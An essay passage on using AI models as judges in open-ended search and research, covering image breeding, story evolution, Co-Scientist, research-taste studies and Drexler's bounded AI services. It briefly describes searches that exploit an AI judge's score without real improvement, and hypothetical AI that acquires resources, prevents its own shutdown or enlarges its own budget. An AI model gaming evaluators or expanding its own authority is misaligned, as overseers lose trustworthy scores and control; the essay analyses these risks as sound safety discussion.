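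Retraining didn't remove the problem. The researchers trained a classifier of handwritten digits to put these images in a separate category, but a new search soon found others that it classified as digits, even after many rounds of retraining. A second network also gave some of the images near-certain scores, so adding another network as a check would have caught only some of them.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

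A classifier is also limited as a substitute for a Picbreeder user because its categories are fixed, so it cannot favour a kind of picture that nobody has labelled. Language models seemed to offer a way round this because they learn from people's writing, which includes a lot about what interests or bores them.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to help decide what a learning program should practise next. A common rule favours tasks on which the program's success rate is changing, but the program can then spend a long time on minor variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI keeps this rule but also asks GPT-3 or GPT-4 which tasks people would find interesting, given what the program can already do. It then multiplies the weight of every task not judged interesting by 0.001. If the program is improving equally fast at one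 interesting task and nine dull ones, the interesting task's share of practice rises from 10% to 99%.

The researchers tested GPT-3's advice in a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 repetitive ones and 1,023 impossible ones. A program that practised tasks at random learned 3 of the 15. One that chose tasks based on its own learning progress learned 9, and adding GPT-3's advice raised that to 14. This is a clear gain, but the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were interesting, and the dull ones were repetitions such as collecting more wood. The experiment therefore didn't test whether GPT-3 could identify promise in something that looked useless, as the person who found wheels in an alien face did.

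Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed the fixed list. A language model proposes a new task for a simulated robot, and a model then writes the code for the task's world and its rewards. A second check compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and discards it if it seems uninteresting. Otherwise a robot trains on it, and the archive keeps both successes and failures as material for later proposals. The starting tasks contained no moving objects, but over 200 rounds the program added moving platforms, levers and buttons. (The researchers skipped the robot training in these longer runs, and assumed that every task could be learned.)

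There is little evidence that people would agree with the model about which tasks are interesting. Faldor and colleagues measured progress by counting the solved tasks that a model judged interesting. Their system did well on this measure, but it had also used a model's judgments of interest to select tasks. The researchers also asked 50 people whether the robot had completed its task, and 72.7% of the answers matched the program's, but this does not measure whether people found the tasks interesting. In the one training run they illustrate, the second check rejected 1 of 23 tasks. Perhaps the first model had already avoided dull tasks, or the check was lenient.

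*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) put a language model into MAP-Elites and compared the results with human ratings. One task was to evolve short stories about a spy and a politician. A model wrote each new story after reading a few from the archive. A model then answered whether it was a good story on the topic, and whether it was closer to romance or to horror. The program used the probability of the first answer as the score and that of the second as the behaviour descriptor.

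This method clearly beat every alternative on the AI's scores, but people's ratings put it about level with the simplest one, which repeatedly asked the model for stories using the same three examples. On a combined measure of quality and variety based on people's ratings, the evolved texts scored 0.772 and the simple method's texts scored 0.767. People rated the quality of individual texts slightly higher for the simple method (4.13 against 3.90). The raters were the researchers and their colleagues, although they didn't know which method had produced which text.

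People and the AI agreed about the kind of text 83% of the time, compared with 80% for two people. They also mostly agreed about quality, but the correlation dropped among texts that the AI scored between 0.995 and 1, which were the ones most likely to win a cell. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrasings that raised the score without improving the story. This is a milder form of what happened with the starfish.

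People also still had to choose the descriptors. When the researchers sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and left out the meeting between the two characters.

Zhang and colleagues had warned of this kind of trouble. They expected any model of what people find interesting to develop faults once a system optimises for what the model rates as interesting, and proposed correcting it with new human judgements as often as necessary. In the following years, other researchers widely used AI models in evolutionary search to select candidates, sort them into kinds and write new ones. In most of these systems, the model did one job within an algorithm that somebody had designed around it. Picbreeder's users had more freedom, and in 2026 a group of researchers gave a model the users' whole role.

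### Picbreeder with no people

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder for vision-language models, which process both images and text. The main model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the start of each session, it received 100 images from the archive, in groups modelled on Picbreeder's front page. It branched from one of them or started from scratch, then bred images with much the same controls as Picbreeder's users. After 20 generations it had to publish one image with a title. Ten sessions ran at once on a shared archive, and fresh copies of the model rated the images from 1 to 5.

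Each run had 2,000 sessions and so produced 2,000 images. The researchers repeated every setting six times with different random seeds. They compared the results with the records of 9,758 images that people had published on the original site and with a version of the program that made every choice at random.

They compared the archives on four measures:

- **Semantic recall** is about recognisable objects. An AI model converts pictures and words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture of a dog lands near the word "dog". For each of 1,824 nouns, the program finds the closest image in the archive, and the measure rises as these matches improve.
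- **Visual coverage** is about how widely the pictures spread out. The program picks 100 images that lie far apart in an embedding of pictures, then finds how large a circle it must draw around each one to take in the whole archive. If most images are near-copies, small circles are enough.
- **Semantic coverage** does the same for meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a one-sentence caption for each image, and the program measures how widely the captions spread.
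- **Tree balance** describes the family tree. It is low when most images descend from a few favourites and high when the branches are of similar size.

Here are the averages:

| Who chose | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on Picbreeder | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
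| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

With the default settings, the model produced more recognisable archives than random choice did, but not more varied ones. Both differences in coverage are within the variation between runs. Random choice has the highest tree balance because picking ancestors at random spreads descendants evenly, so higher balance isn't necessarily better.

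### Favourites and near-copies

The tree balance was low because the model kept branching from the same images. It also started from scratch less often than people did. Its archives filled up with slight variations on a few forms, such as foxes and fishbones.

Earle and colleagues compare the ancestry of two similar cars, one bred by people and one by the model. The people's published images went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The model's went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then a car. People seem to have taken larger leaps in meaning, perhaps helped by the round shapes that a face, a frog and a car share. After the bird, the model's images were all of cars or car parts. The researchers chose this single pair of lineages because the cars looked alike, so it illustrates the difference but is weak evidence for it.

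They then tried three changes that might bring the model closer to people.

The first change replaced some of the model's selections with random ones. With a quarter of the selections random, visual coverage rose from 0.614 to 0.638 and semantic coverage from 0.696 to 0.717, and the images stayed about as recognisable. With half or more random, the images became less recognisable. The family tree hardly changed at a quarter, because the random choices were made within a session. The model still chose which image to branch from, and it kept choosing the same ones.

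Giving the model a longer memory helped even less. By default, it could see the current screen and the one before. When it could see only the current screen, it published duplicates, and visual coverage fell to 0.527, well below random choice. When it could see ten earlier screens, coverage was lower still (0.512), and several archives contained many almost photographic soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that a long record of its own choices reinforced whatever the model had already decided to make. When the model could see the full session, coverage recovered to roughly the default level, but those runs also included an extra instruction to explain how each published image was new. The model never saw earlier sessions, so the experiment doesn't show how remembering them would affect its choices.

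The third change, which had the largest effect, was to give each session a short personality trait drawn at random from 1,000 written by another model. One trait was "You act like a plumber searching for leaks in the visual pipes." Others were closer to goals, such as looking for a shape like a kite.

Ten personalities made little difference to coverage, because each stayed in its own part of the archive. One selected for the dry red of terracotta and published many nearly identical red squares. With a hundred personalities, visual coverage rose to 0.659, and with a thousand, both coverage measures came close to the human figures. Earle and colleagues suggest that in a large group, the 100 images on offer rarely include the kind a personality selects for, so it has to start from one that suited another personality, much as Picbreeder's car began from an image that suited another user.

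There is also a simpler explanation. In a run of 2,000 sessions, each personality gets about 200 sessions if there are ten personalities, but only about two if there are a thousand, which is too few for any one preference to fill the archive with red squares. The researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving each personality a single session and controlling which images it sees first.

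### Diverse captions for meaningless pictures

Between 10% and 20% of the images in the archives with many personalities were dense, mostly grey patterns that didn't depict anything, a serious fault that was almost absent under the other settings. Even so, the thousand-personality archives had the highest semantic coverage in the experiment, slightly above that of the human archive.

The measure can reward such pictures because it compares captions. If Gemini describes one grey tangle as a feather and the next as a city at night, the captions are far apart, even though the pictures would look similar to a person.

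A few odd images can also change this kind of measure greatly. For example, if an archive has four images at positions 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line, two circles centered at 0 and 6 cover them all with a radius of 1. With the same centers, adding one image at 3 raises the required radius to 3. The real measure uses 100 circles, so one stray image wouldn't have this effect, but 10% to 20% of 2,000 images is 200 to 400. If their captions are scattered widely enough, they could determine the result almost by themselves. Recalculating coverage without these patterns would show how much of the gain was real.

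Earle and colleagues compare the patterns to the images that fooled classifiers. They suggest that successive personalities may have shaped a pattern until the model could interpret it as many different things, such as a feather under one personality and a lightning storm under another. They propose captioning each image several times, since the descriptions should vary for a meaningless pattern but not for a picture of a fish. An exploration service could also filter images this way with little computation, although it would miss any pattern that the model consistently mistakes for the same thing.

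The visual measure, which doesn't use captions, also rose with the number of personalities, from 0.614 to 0.665, so some of the added variety is probably visible in the pictures. But this measure still relies on an AI embedding, and no person rated the archives in a controlled study. Earle and colleagues say the human archive looks more evocative and refined to them. If they are right, their measures miss much of the difference, because a run with 100 personalities has the same semantic recall as the human archive, 0.089.

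### Was it a fair contest?

Several features of the experiment may have made the model look worse than it had to. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far behind the models of late 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model in the same family, did worse. It kept refining a few forms, particularly mushrooms. Smaller models had the opposite problem and filled their archives with fine-grained noise. Greater general ability evidently didn't guarantee better exploration, though a comparison of two models is too little evidence to predict how current ones would do. The prompts and settings may also have happened to suit the older model.

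The prompt told the model to evolve images that "resemble familiar real-world objects", an instruction Picbreeder's users didn't have. This criterion is less specific than a fixed target like the Skull, but it still gives the model a reason to keep refining an image of a fox and to pass over a strange shape that could be a useful stepping stone. It should also help the model on semantic recall, which rewards familiar objects. The experiment therefore shows less than it might about how a model explores without being told what to look for.

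The two groups may not have bred quite the same kind of picture either. Earle and colleagues list four functions for the networks' hidden nodes: sigmoid, sine, cosine and identity. Kumar and colleagues, who supplied the human data, also list Gaussian and tanh for the original site. Without the Gaussian, cosine can still produce mirror symmetry, but single, soft-edged shapes such as the pale column are harder to draw. This might account for a little of the difference in refinement.

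People could also stop when they liked. Their Picbreeder sessions ranged from 1 to 765 generations, while the model had to publish at generation 20 whether or not it had found anything worth sharing. The researchers imposed this rule because the model, when allowed to choose, published almost at once and treated every small variation as worth sharing. The fixed length hides one of the clearest differences between the model and people, who could tell when they had found something worth sharing and when to keep going.

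The human figures come from a single archive, Picbreeder, and nobody knows how different a second one with other early users would have been. The archive's images also came from the minority of visitors who cared enough to publish, which makes them a demanding standard for 2,000 compulsory sessions.

The researchers took a skull that had evolved in one of the automated runs and changed its network's weights one at a time, as Kumar and colleagues had done with the original Skull. The picture changed smoothly and mostly remained a skull, whereas the copy trained by gradient descent had fallen apart. No single weight opened the mouth or closed an eye, but images bred by a model may still be much better starting points for further breeding than images fitted to a target. The skull came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the smaller models whose archives were full of noise, so even a poor archive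 can contain a good starting point.

### Judgement or variety?

Picbreeder's many users had different tastes, and they may also have judged images better than the default model. Giving the model personalities was an attempt to add variety in taste without changing the quality of its judgment. This closed much of the gap between the model and the human users on the coverage measures, which suggests that a good part of the default model's sameness came from having the same preferences in every session.

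Even a thousand personality prompts only imitate the variety among people, because the prompts change what the model looks for while the same model still interprets every picture. If it mistakes a grey tangle for a feather, it can do so whether it is prompted to act as a plumber, a dancer or someone looking for terracotta. People differ in their errors as well as in what they look for, so when one person publishes a meaningless pattern, the next can see that it is meaningless and leave it alone.

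Bradley and colleagues suggest using several different models as judges, in the hope that their blind spots differ. Earle and colleagues tried something close to this by randomly assigning one of several Gemini models to each session, but Gemini 2.5 Pro alone did better on semantic recall than the mixture. Models from one company probably share many blind spots, though, and a mixture that includes weaker models will also make more poor choices. Using models from different developers would be a stronger test of the idea.

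Judgement probably matters separately from variety. The thousand personalities had more varied tastes than any real group, yet their archives contained the most meaningless patterns. Ten people were responsible for over half of Picbreeder's top-rated images. I suspect that people's varied tastes provided unusual starting points and their judgement determined which were worth another 20 generations. The experiment can't confirm this because it has no condition in which one person does all the choosing.

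The old Picbreeder records might allow a comparison between one person and the model. A single user published more than 2,500 images, which is more than a whole automated run. If the surviving data show who made what, researchers could compare 2,000 of that person's images with 2,000 of the default model's. A much wider spread in the person's images would point to judgement, while a similar spread would point to variety. The comparison would be imperfect because the user could branch from other people's images, while the model could branch only from its own. People who don't know where the images came from would also need to mark the ones in both sets that they would like to continue, since grey tangles might again score well on coverage alone.

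## Choosing among machine-generated research ideas

Picbreeder's users could judge a picture in about a second because the picture was the finished result. A research hypothesis is a proposal for work that nobody has done yet, so people choosing among hypotheses are judging descriptions of that work.

The delay before each result limits how much repeated selection can achieve. The average Picbreeder image took about 151 generations of fifteen pictures each. At one second per picture, a person could look at all of them in 38 minutes. If the candidates were hypotheses that took three months to test, and a laboratory could test fifteen at once, 151 generations would take 38 years.

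A failed experiment also uses up money, materials and time on shared equipment, while a Picbreeder user who disliked a batch could press Back and lose only a few seconds. Scientists therefore have a good reason to avoid strange candidates, which image breeders could follow for fun.

Promise is also harder to see in a research idea than in an image. Anyone looking at Picbreeder's alien face could see two round shapes, and a picture that looks like a car needs no further test, but a hypothesis can read well and be false. The part that proves useful for later work may be an unexpected measurement that appears only during the experiment.

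How much this matters depends on the field. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* contrasts mathematical proofs, which people can check against formal rules, with predictions about proteins, which need tests in living systems. DeBardeleben's *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open mathematical problems and released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, many with computer-checkable proofs. Even in mathematics, mathematicians still have to decide which results to study and build on.

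### How Co-Scientist picks hypotheses

Co-Scientist, an AI system that Google published in *Nature* in May 2026, generates hypotheses and ranks them for scientists. A scientist gives it a research goal in ordinary language. As Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) explains, several agents based on the Gemini model then divide up the work:

1. A generation agent proposes hypotheses, drawing on scientific papers and data.
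2. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps the system cover a wide range.
3. A reflection agent reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty.
4. A ranking agent compares them in pairs, using simulated debates.
5. An evolution agent refines and combines the top-ranked hypotheses.
6. A meta-review agent draws on the debates to improve the process, and writes the final proposal for the scientist.

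The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. The winner of each comparison gains points and the loser loses them, with larger changes when the lower-rated side wins. Under the usual chess formula, a hypothesis with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. The ratings are based on Gemini's judgments of which hypotheses are more convincing, made before anyone has tested them.

People set the goal. The tournament then determines which hypotheses are developed further. In the published tests, DeBardeleben notes, experts chose which proposals got laboratory time.

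Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* lists three biomedical tests, on leukaemia drugs, liver fibrosis (scarring) and antibiotic resistance. In the leukaemia test, some of the existing drugs that Co-Scientist suggested killed cancer cells selectively at concentrations relevant to treatment.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives the background to the antibiotic test. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread resistance, and had not published the answer. Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five explanations within two days. The top-ranked one was the team's own hypothesis, that the bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species. Because the right answer was known but unpublished, this is an unusually good check on the ranking. But it covers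 only one problem, and Penadés already knew which question to ask from years of research.

In a liver fibrosis project, the Stanford researcher Gary Peltz picked two existing drugs to test and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted regeneration. The result is encouraging for Co-Scientist, but five drugs are too few to compare a person's judgement with a machine's. If two of the five drugs worked and the five had been divided at random, Co-Scientist's three would have included both 30% of the time.

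Neither story shows whether the tournament rejected any good hypotheses. To find out, a laboratory would have to test some low-ranked ones as well. This matters because Co-Scientist develops the hypotheses that win, so a strange one that keeps losing debates will probably have few descendants, even if it could have led to something good.

### More ideas than experiments

Scientists were already short of time to test ideas, and AI seems to be adding to their backlog. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026). About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Of the scientists who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

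These are people's own estimates, and the researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A growing backlog is not necessarily bad, since a list of hypotheses is as easy to store as Picbreeder's archive, but finding the good ones is difficult.

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes three teams who fell behind in this way. In 33 logged interactions with AI, they accepted one result, modified five, rejected none and recorded no decision on the other 27. One team complained of having "No time to consume AI generated results", and all three named the same problem. Three teams are a small sample, however, and a missing record doesn't prove that nobody read the output.

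Running the machine for longer doesn't necessarily give people better ideas to choose from. DeBardeleben cites a system that built a network of concepts over up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts were no further from its starting point than earlier ones, although it kept finding connections among the concepts it had. At that stage, a fresh start or an experiment may be more useful than another round.

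### Which ideas scientists favour

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of scientists' choices, asked people about ideas close to their own work. It invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the question and background from each paper, and 26 other models proposed hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. The 6,749 scientists who took part each rated five clearly different hypotheses on their novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and on how willing they would be to adopt them.

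They preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They considered these less novel, but more feasible and more likely to be true. Their willingness to adopt an idea was linked most strongly to how likely they thought it was to be true (coefficient 0.31), followed by feasibility (0.13) and novelty (0.12).

This looks like a bias against stepping stones, though some of it may be good judgement. The authors had already finished their papers, so they often had evidence for their own hypotheses, and a similar idea could be more probable. Caution also makes sense when a test takes months. Biologists and medical researchers gave probability extra weight, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the high cost of failed experiments in those fields. Still, someone who prefers probable, familiar ideas would rarely pick a strange one that might be a stepping stone, as the alien face was.

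Nobody tested these hypotheses, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the scientists picked well. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Si and colleagues in which experts at first rated ideas from AI models higher than ideas from people, but the advantage narrowed once researchers had carried the ideas out. A well-written proposal can evidently hide problems that become obvious when somebody tries to do the work.

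Better tools might show people more before they choose. *HALO* (Jeon, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a tool for chemists who design drugs. It groups AI-generated molecules by the properties they improve or worsen, such as absorption and toxicity. A language model explains the patterns and suggests ways to combine the strengths of different groups. Ten medicinal chemists rated HALO above a tool with the same AI model but without this support, and thought it led to better and more varied molecules. Many had a sudden insight, after which they relied less on the AI and edited more by hand. This is quite close to a Picbreeder user noticing wheels in a face. But the ratings reflect the chemists' opinions, and a molecule that looks good on screen can still fail in the laboratory.

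### Can a model learn research taste?

Scientists call this kind of judgement *research taste*, a sense of which problems are worth pursuing and which methods are worth trying. A model with research taste could sort through the backlog of ideas before a person looked at them.

Current models don't seem to acquire it automatically. Bao and colleagues asked three of them to rate the hypotheses, using the same instructions the scientists were given. The correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, partly because the models gave almost everything a score slightly above the middle.

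Training a model on scientists' ratings helped it predict them. Given two hypotheses that the same biologist had rated, the trained model identified the one with the higher rating 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Bao and colleagues compare this with conference reviewers, who agree with one another about which of two papers is better 61% of the time. The comparison shows how much experts disagree, but it does not show that the model judges better than a reviewer, because comparing whole papers is a different task from predicting one biologist's ratings of short hypotheses.

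Taste also differs from person to person. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, asked two PhD researchers and three AI models to rate the same 2,000 research ideas. They trained a separate model on each set of ratings and tested how often it ranked two ideas in the same order as a given researcher. The models trained on the researchers' own ratings were right 77% and 80% of the time. Testing each of these models on the other researcher's preferences lowered accuracy only to 75%. Models trained on the AI models' ratings were right between 46% and 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

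The two people therefore agreed more with each other than with the AI judges. Some of this gap may come from the instructions, since the people gave one overall rating and the AI judges added up seven separate scores.

Gu and colleagues also used the trained models to generate new ideas. The PhD researchers preferred these to ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 comparisons in one set and 17 of 30 in another. This is weak evidence, because random choices would favor the trained models in at least 36 of 60 comparisons about 8% of the time.

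Another approach is to ask models what a project should do next. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, made 80 pairs of directions from 19 machine-learning papers. In each pair, one direction came from the paper's authors and the other from a similar paper. Eight models saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted as agreement only if the model picked the authors' direction both times. Agreement ranged from 45% to 67.5%, compared with 25% for random choice. Picking the direction whose wording was closer to the project's description would have matched the authors in 80% of pairs.

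In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the direction the authors had not proposed. In these cases, the models often favoured scaling a method up or applying it more generally. Ten people judged some of the pairs and chose the authors' direction 61% of the time, but they saw each pair only once, so random choice would have given 50%. Since people also disagree with the authors fairly often, a model that does so may have found a reasonable alternative.

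A model of a person's taste could save them a lot of reading, but it would tend to hold them to their earlier preferences, as a penalty for drift would.

### Why matching a community is not enough

Zhong and colleagues compared AI ideas with the choices of research communities. They gave papers published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science to agents built on six language models. The agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with papers the same communities published between January and August 2026.

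The comparison covers both the papers that a proposal cites and the idea it contains. A language model summarises each idea under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another check looks for matches under each heading, and rare matches count for more. If a share p of the human papers have a match under a heading, its weight is

w = −log₂ p

If half the papers match another paper on the problem and one in sixteen match another on the research plan, a shared problem has a weight of 1 and a shared plan has a weight of 4.

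Human papers also differ a lot from one another. In machine-learning systems, one of the four areas, the 2026 papers scored only 13.6% when compared with one another. The AI proposals averaged about 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on citations. They often addressed the same problems as the human papers but seldom proposed the same approaches or plans. Adding more proposals brought only small gains. Models that might have seen the 2026 papers in training did no better than older ones, so memorised answers don't explain the scores.

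IdeaTaste is a good test of whether AI proposes what researchers are about to do. But the value of a stepping stone depends on what it leads to, which may take much longer than eight months to appear, as computers did after vacuum tubes. Research communities also follow funding, equipment and fashion, so an idea can match their work without being especially good. And an AI system that perfectly predicted the next year's papers would add little to what people were going to do anyway.

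Zhong and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They asked experts to review proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. Proposals that matched no human paper got the worst ratings, which suggests that most were weak rather than overlooked. This is the best evidence for their measure, although the experts only predicted whether ideas would succeed, without testing them.

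An average can also hide rare exceptions, like the images outside Picbreeder's top-rated list that had top-rated children. Unmatched proposals could likewise be mostly poor but include a few that matter a great deal. To find out, researchers could fund a random sample of them and follow the later work for several years.

### Do AI suggestions make research more alike?

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied messages from 1,819 scientists in a ChatGPT programme for academic researchers. OpenAI's summary of the study, also titled *Science at the Frontier*, reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. When they explored broad directions, they often asked the AI to propose some. For specific research questions, they usually supplied the idea and asked for help refining it. Different scientists could therefore end up in the same few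 areas even if each wrote their own question.

Bao and colleagues found that models without step-by-step reasoning gave hypotheses very similar to one another's for the same paper, while reasoning models covered a wider range. People rarely propose that two things are unrelated, and all 26 models were even less likely to do so. Such hypotheses can save other researchers from following a false lead, but journals publish few of them, so models have few examples to learn from.

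Prompts can make the ideas more varied. In IdeaTaste's machine-learning systems area, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% on variety of ideas when agents chose freely, compared with 85% for human papers. The score rose to 53% when each agent got a topic and could consult earlier proposals, but the match with human ideas rose only from 1.4% to 2.3%. The many personalities in the Picbreeder experiment also added variety, some of it meaningless.

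It is harder to show that science as a whole is narrowing. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that AI benefits individual scientists while science covers less ground. Codreanu and colleagues report that scientists describe a shift towards safer questions. Bao and colleagues analysed almost 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They found that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a growing share of abstracts reported no negative findings, reversing an earlier decline. In medicine, the range of research first widened and then shrank.

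The timing of the contraction is consistent with an effect of AI but doesn't prove that AI caused it. Medical research also changed direction during the COVID-19 pandemic and again afterwards, which could explain some of the contraction. None of these studies gave AI suggestions to a random half of a group of scientists and compared what the two halves chose. No one knows how many AI suggestions reach published work either, which Liao calls an important open question in 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese news report on the ChatGPT study.

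DeBardeleben compares the danger to a familiar failure of genetic algorithms, in which selection removes alternatives before the search has explored them properly. Judging proposals one at a time can't prevent this, because each may look sensible even if all of them depend on the same mistaken assumption. DeBardeleben therefore suggests that laboratories reserve some capacity for experiments that could prove the shared assumption wrong. A laboratory with room for twenty experiments might give two places to proposals that contradict the other eighteen, even if those two rank near the bottom.

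## An exploration service: what is bounded and which criteria remain

A laboratory with room for twenty experiments needs a short, varied list of candidates. An exploration service would write that list but should not start the experiments. Its limits come from Drexler's account of AI services, but it lacks the measure of how well the job went that those services usually have.

### Drexler's bounded services

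*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues for picturing advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a task, rather than as a single agent that pursues its own goals in the world. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, Drexler describes a service as doing what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

Drexler's favourite example is a translation system. It may use broad knowledge of the world, but its task ends with the sentence it is translating. Acquiring more computers or preventing its own shutdown would only waste effort, although both could help an agent with a long-term goal. The limits also cover purpose, scope of action and permissible side effects, so a system for studying cancer would run experiments only in particular laboratories. A fixed copy of a system can also perform one task after another without carrying anything over.

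Drexler expects machines to take over decisions that need great speed, such as guiding a missile, while people keep the strategic ones. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Even a person in a hurry can pick one from a short menu.

The system can write the menu without a single score by dropping an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, a rule known as Pareto optimality. Suppose plan A costs $1 million and has a 30% risk of failure, B costs $3 million with a 10% risk, and C costs $4 million with a 20% risk. The system drops C because B is cheaper and safer, but keeps A and B. This doesn't require anyone to decide how much safety is worth, but someone must first choose cost and risk as the criteria.

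Drexler also argues that a task can be well defined in practice without a formal specification. Nobody has written down exactly what it means to translate a sentence, for instance, but developers convey the task through examples, a training measure and limits on resources.

The same reasoning applies to biomedical research. Drexler quotes a warning that an AI told to cure cancer might kidnap people as test subjects, and replies that nobody needs to hand over the whole task. Different systems could model cells, develop techniques and run experiments. People could oversee funding, tests on living subjects and the treatment of patients without first having to define human welfare.

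This is encouraging for open-ended search, because nobody can define an interesting picture either. But a criterion can exist without being written down, and a translation system's training measure still rewards some translations over others. The closest thing to an exploration service in Drexler's report is a system for engineering design. It generates candidates, simulates them, scores them against objectives and constraints, and stores new designs in a shared library for later projects. An exploration service would keep this library, which is much like an archive, but drop the objectives.

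### What the critics object to

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He also argues that many tasks don't split neatly into parts. Writing the critique, for example, required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, adds that systems trained as a whole have tended to outperform systems whose structure people designed.

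These objections matter little for image breeding, where every run is the same task and a person remembers the overall impression from one run to the next. They matter more for research, where a hypothesis may make sense only to someone who has followed the earlier ones. A run that starts without memory has to recover that history from its inputs.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) questions whether thinking and agency can be separated at all. People who are trying to understand something decide which books to read and whom to ask, and an AI may need to make similar decisions to be equally capable. An exploration service makes such decisions thousands of times per run when it chooses where to search next. In this mild sense it is already an agent, so it has to be limited by restricting its actions, such as by preventing it from extending the run or acting on the results.

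In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai points out that a bounded planner can still return a dangerous plan. Someone in a hurry could also remove the part that makes plans readable for people and pass them straight to a machine.

Language models have since weakened the idea that different tasks need different systems. One model can translate, write code and suggest experiments, and with another prompt it can act as an agent. In Drexler's 2023 open agency model, some models propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out bounded tasks, with opportunities for oversight. Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compares this to an institution in which planning teams write alternatives, decision-makers choose, and operational units work within set budgets.

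This version is easier to defend because it doesn't require a model to be narrow, but it makes the limits depend on the people who run the system. A translation program from 2016 couldn't have ordered laboratory supplies, whereas a current model that works as a translator may only lack permission to.

### The service as a procedure

For images like Picbreeder's, a person would first give the service some published networks to start from, a method of variation, descriptors that sort pictures into kinds, a budget and a list of permitted actions. They could also add a quality filter. The service would then do the following:

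1. It copies the starting networks into a working archive and leaves the originals unchanged.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, makes a variant and measures the variant's descriptors.
3. It stores the variant with a link to its parent. If the variant is new or good enough by the rules of the run, it also gets a place in the archive and can become a parent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.
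5. It returns the archive, the lineage of every candidate and a log of what it rejected and why, and it puts a small selection on the screen.
6. It stops, and it cannot start another run.

Saving the rejected candidates guards against descriptors that turn out to be wrong, and for images it takes little storage. A Picbreeder network of average size needs roughly two kilobytes, so half a million would take about a gigabyte.

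The list of permitted actions matters little when the service explores pictures, because it only has to compute images and write them to a folder. In a laboratory, the list might allow a week's use of one instrument and forbid ordering materials.

The person should set the budget and the permitted actions somewhere the search can't change them. *Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks an AI tool for the best plan with the resources they have, the tool is itself one of those resources. It is often a very effective one, so the best plan may include using it more widely. An exploration service that could propose its own next budget would raise the same problem.

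### A stopping rule without a success test

A stopping rule determines when a run ends, while a success test determines whether it found what somebody wanted. "Stop after 10,000 candidates" is only a stopping rule, but "Stop when a robot reaches the exit" is also a success test. An exploration service is *criteria-free* in the narrow sense that it has no success test fixed in advance. Woolley and Stanley's Novelty runs, which ended when the screen was full, also had no such test.

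The service has no success test to determine when to stop, so it always creates 10,000 candidates, even if the best picture appears after 300 or nothing interesting has appeared by the end. Picbreeder's users, by contrast, could stop whenever they liked.

A person could get some of this back by watching the run and interrupting it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already work this way. According to the newsletter Latent Space, new users let it act without approving each step about 20% of the time. Experienced users do so more than 50% of the time, but they also interrupt it almost twice as often as new users.

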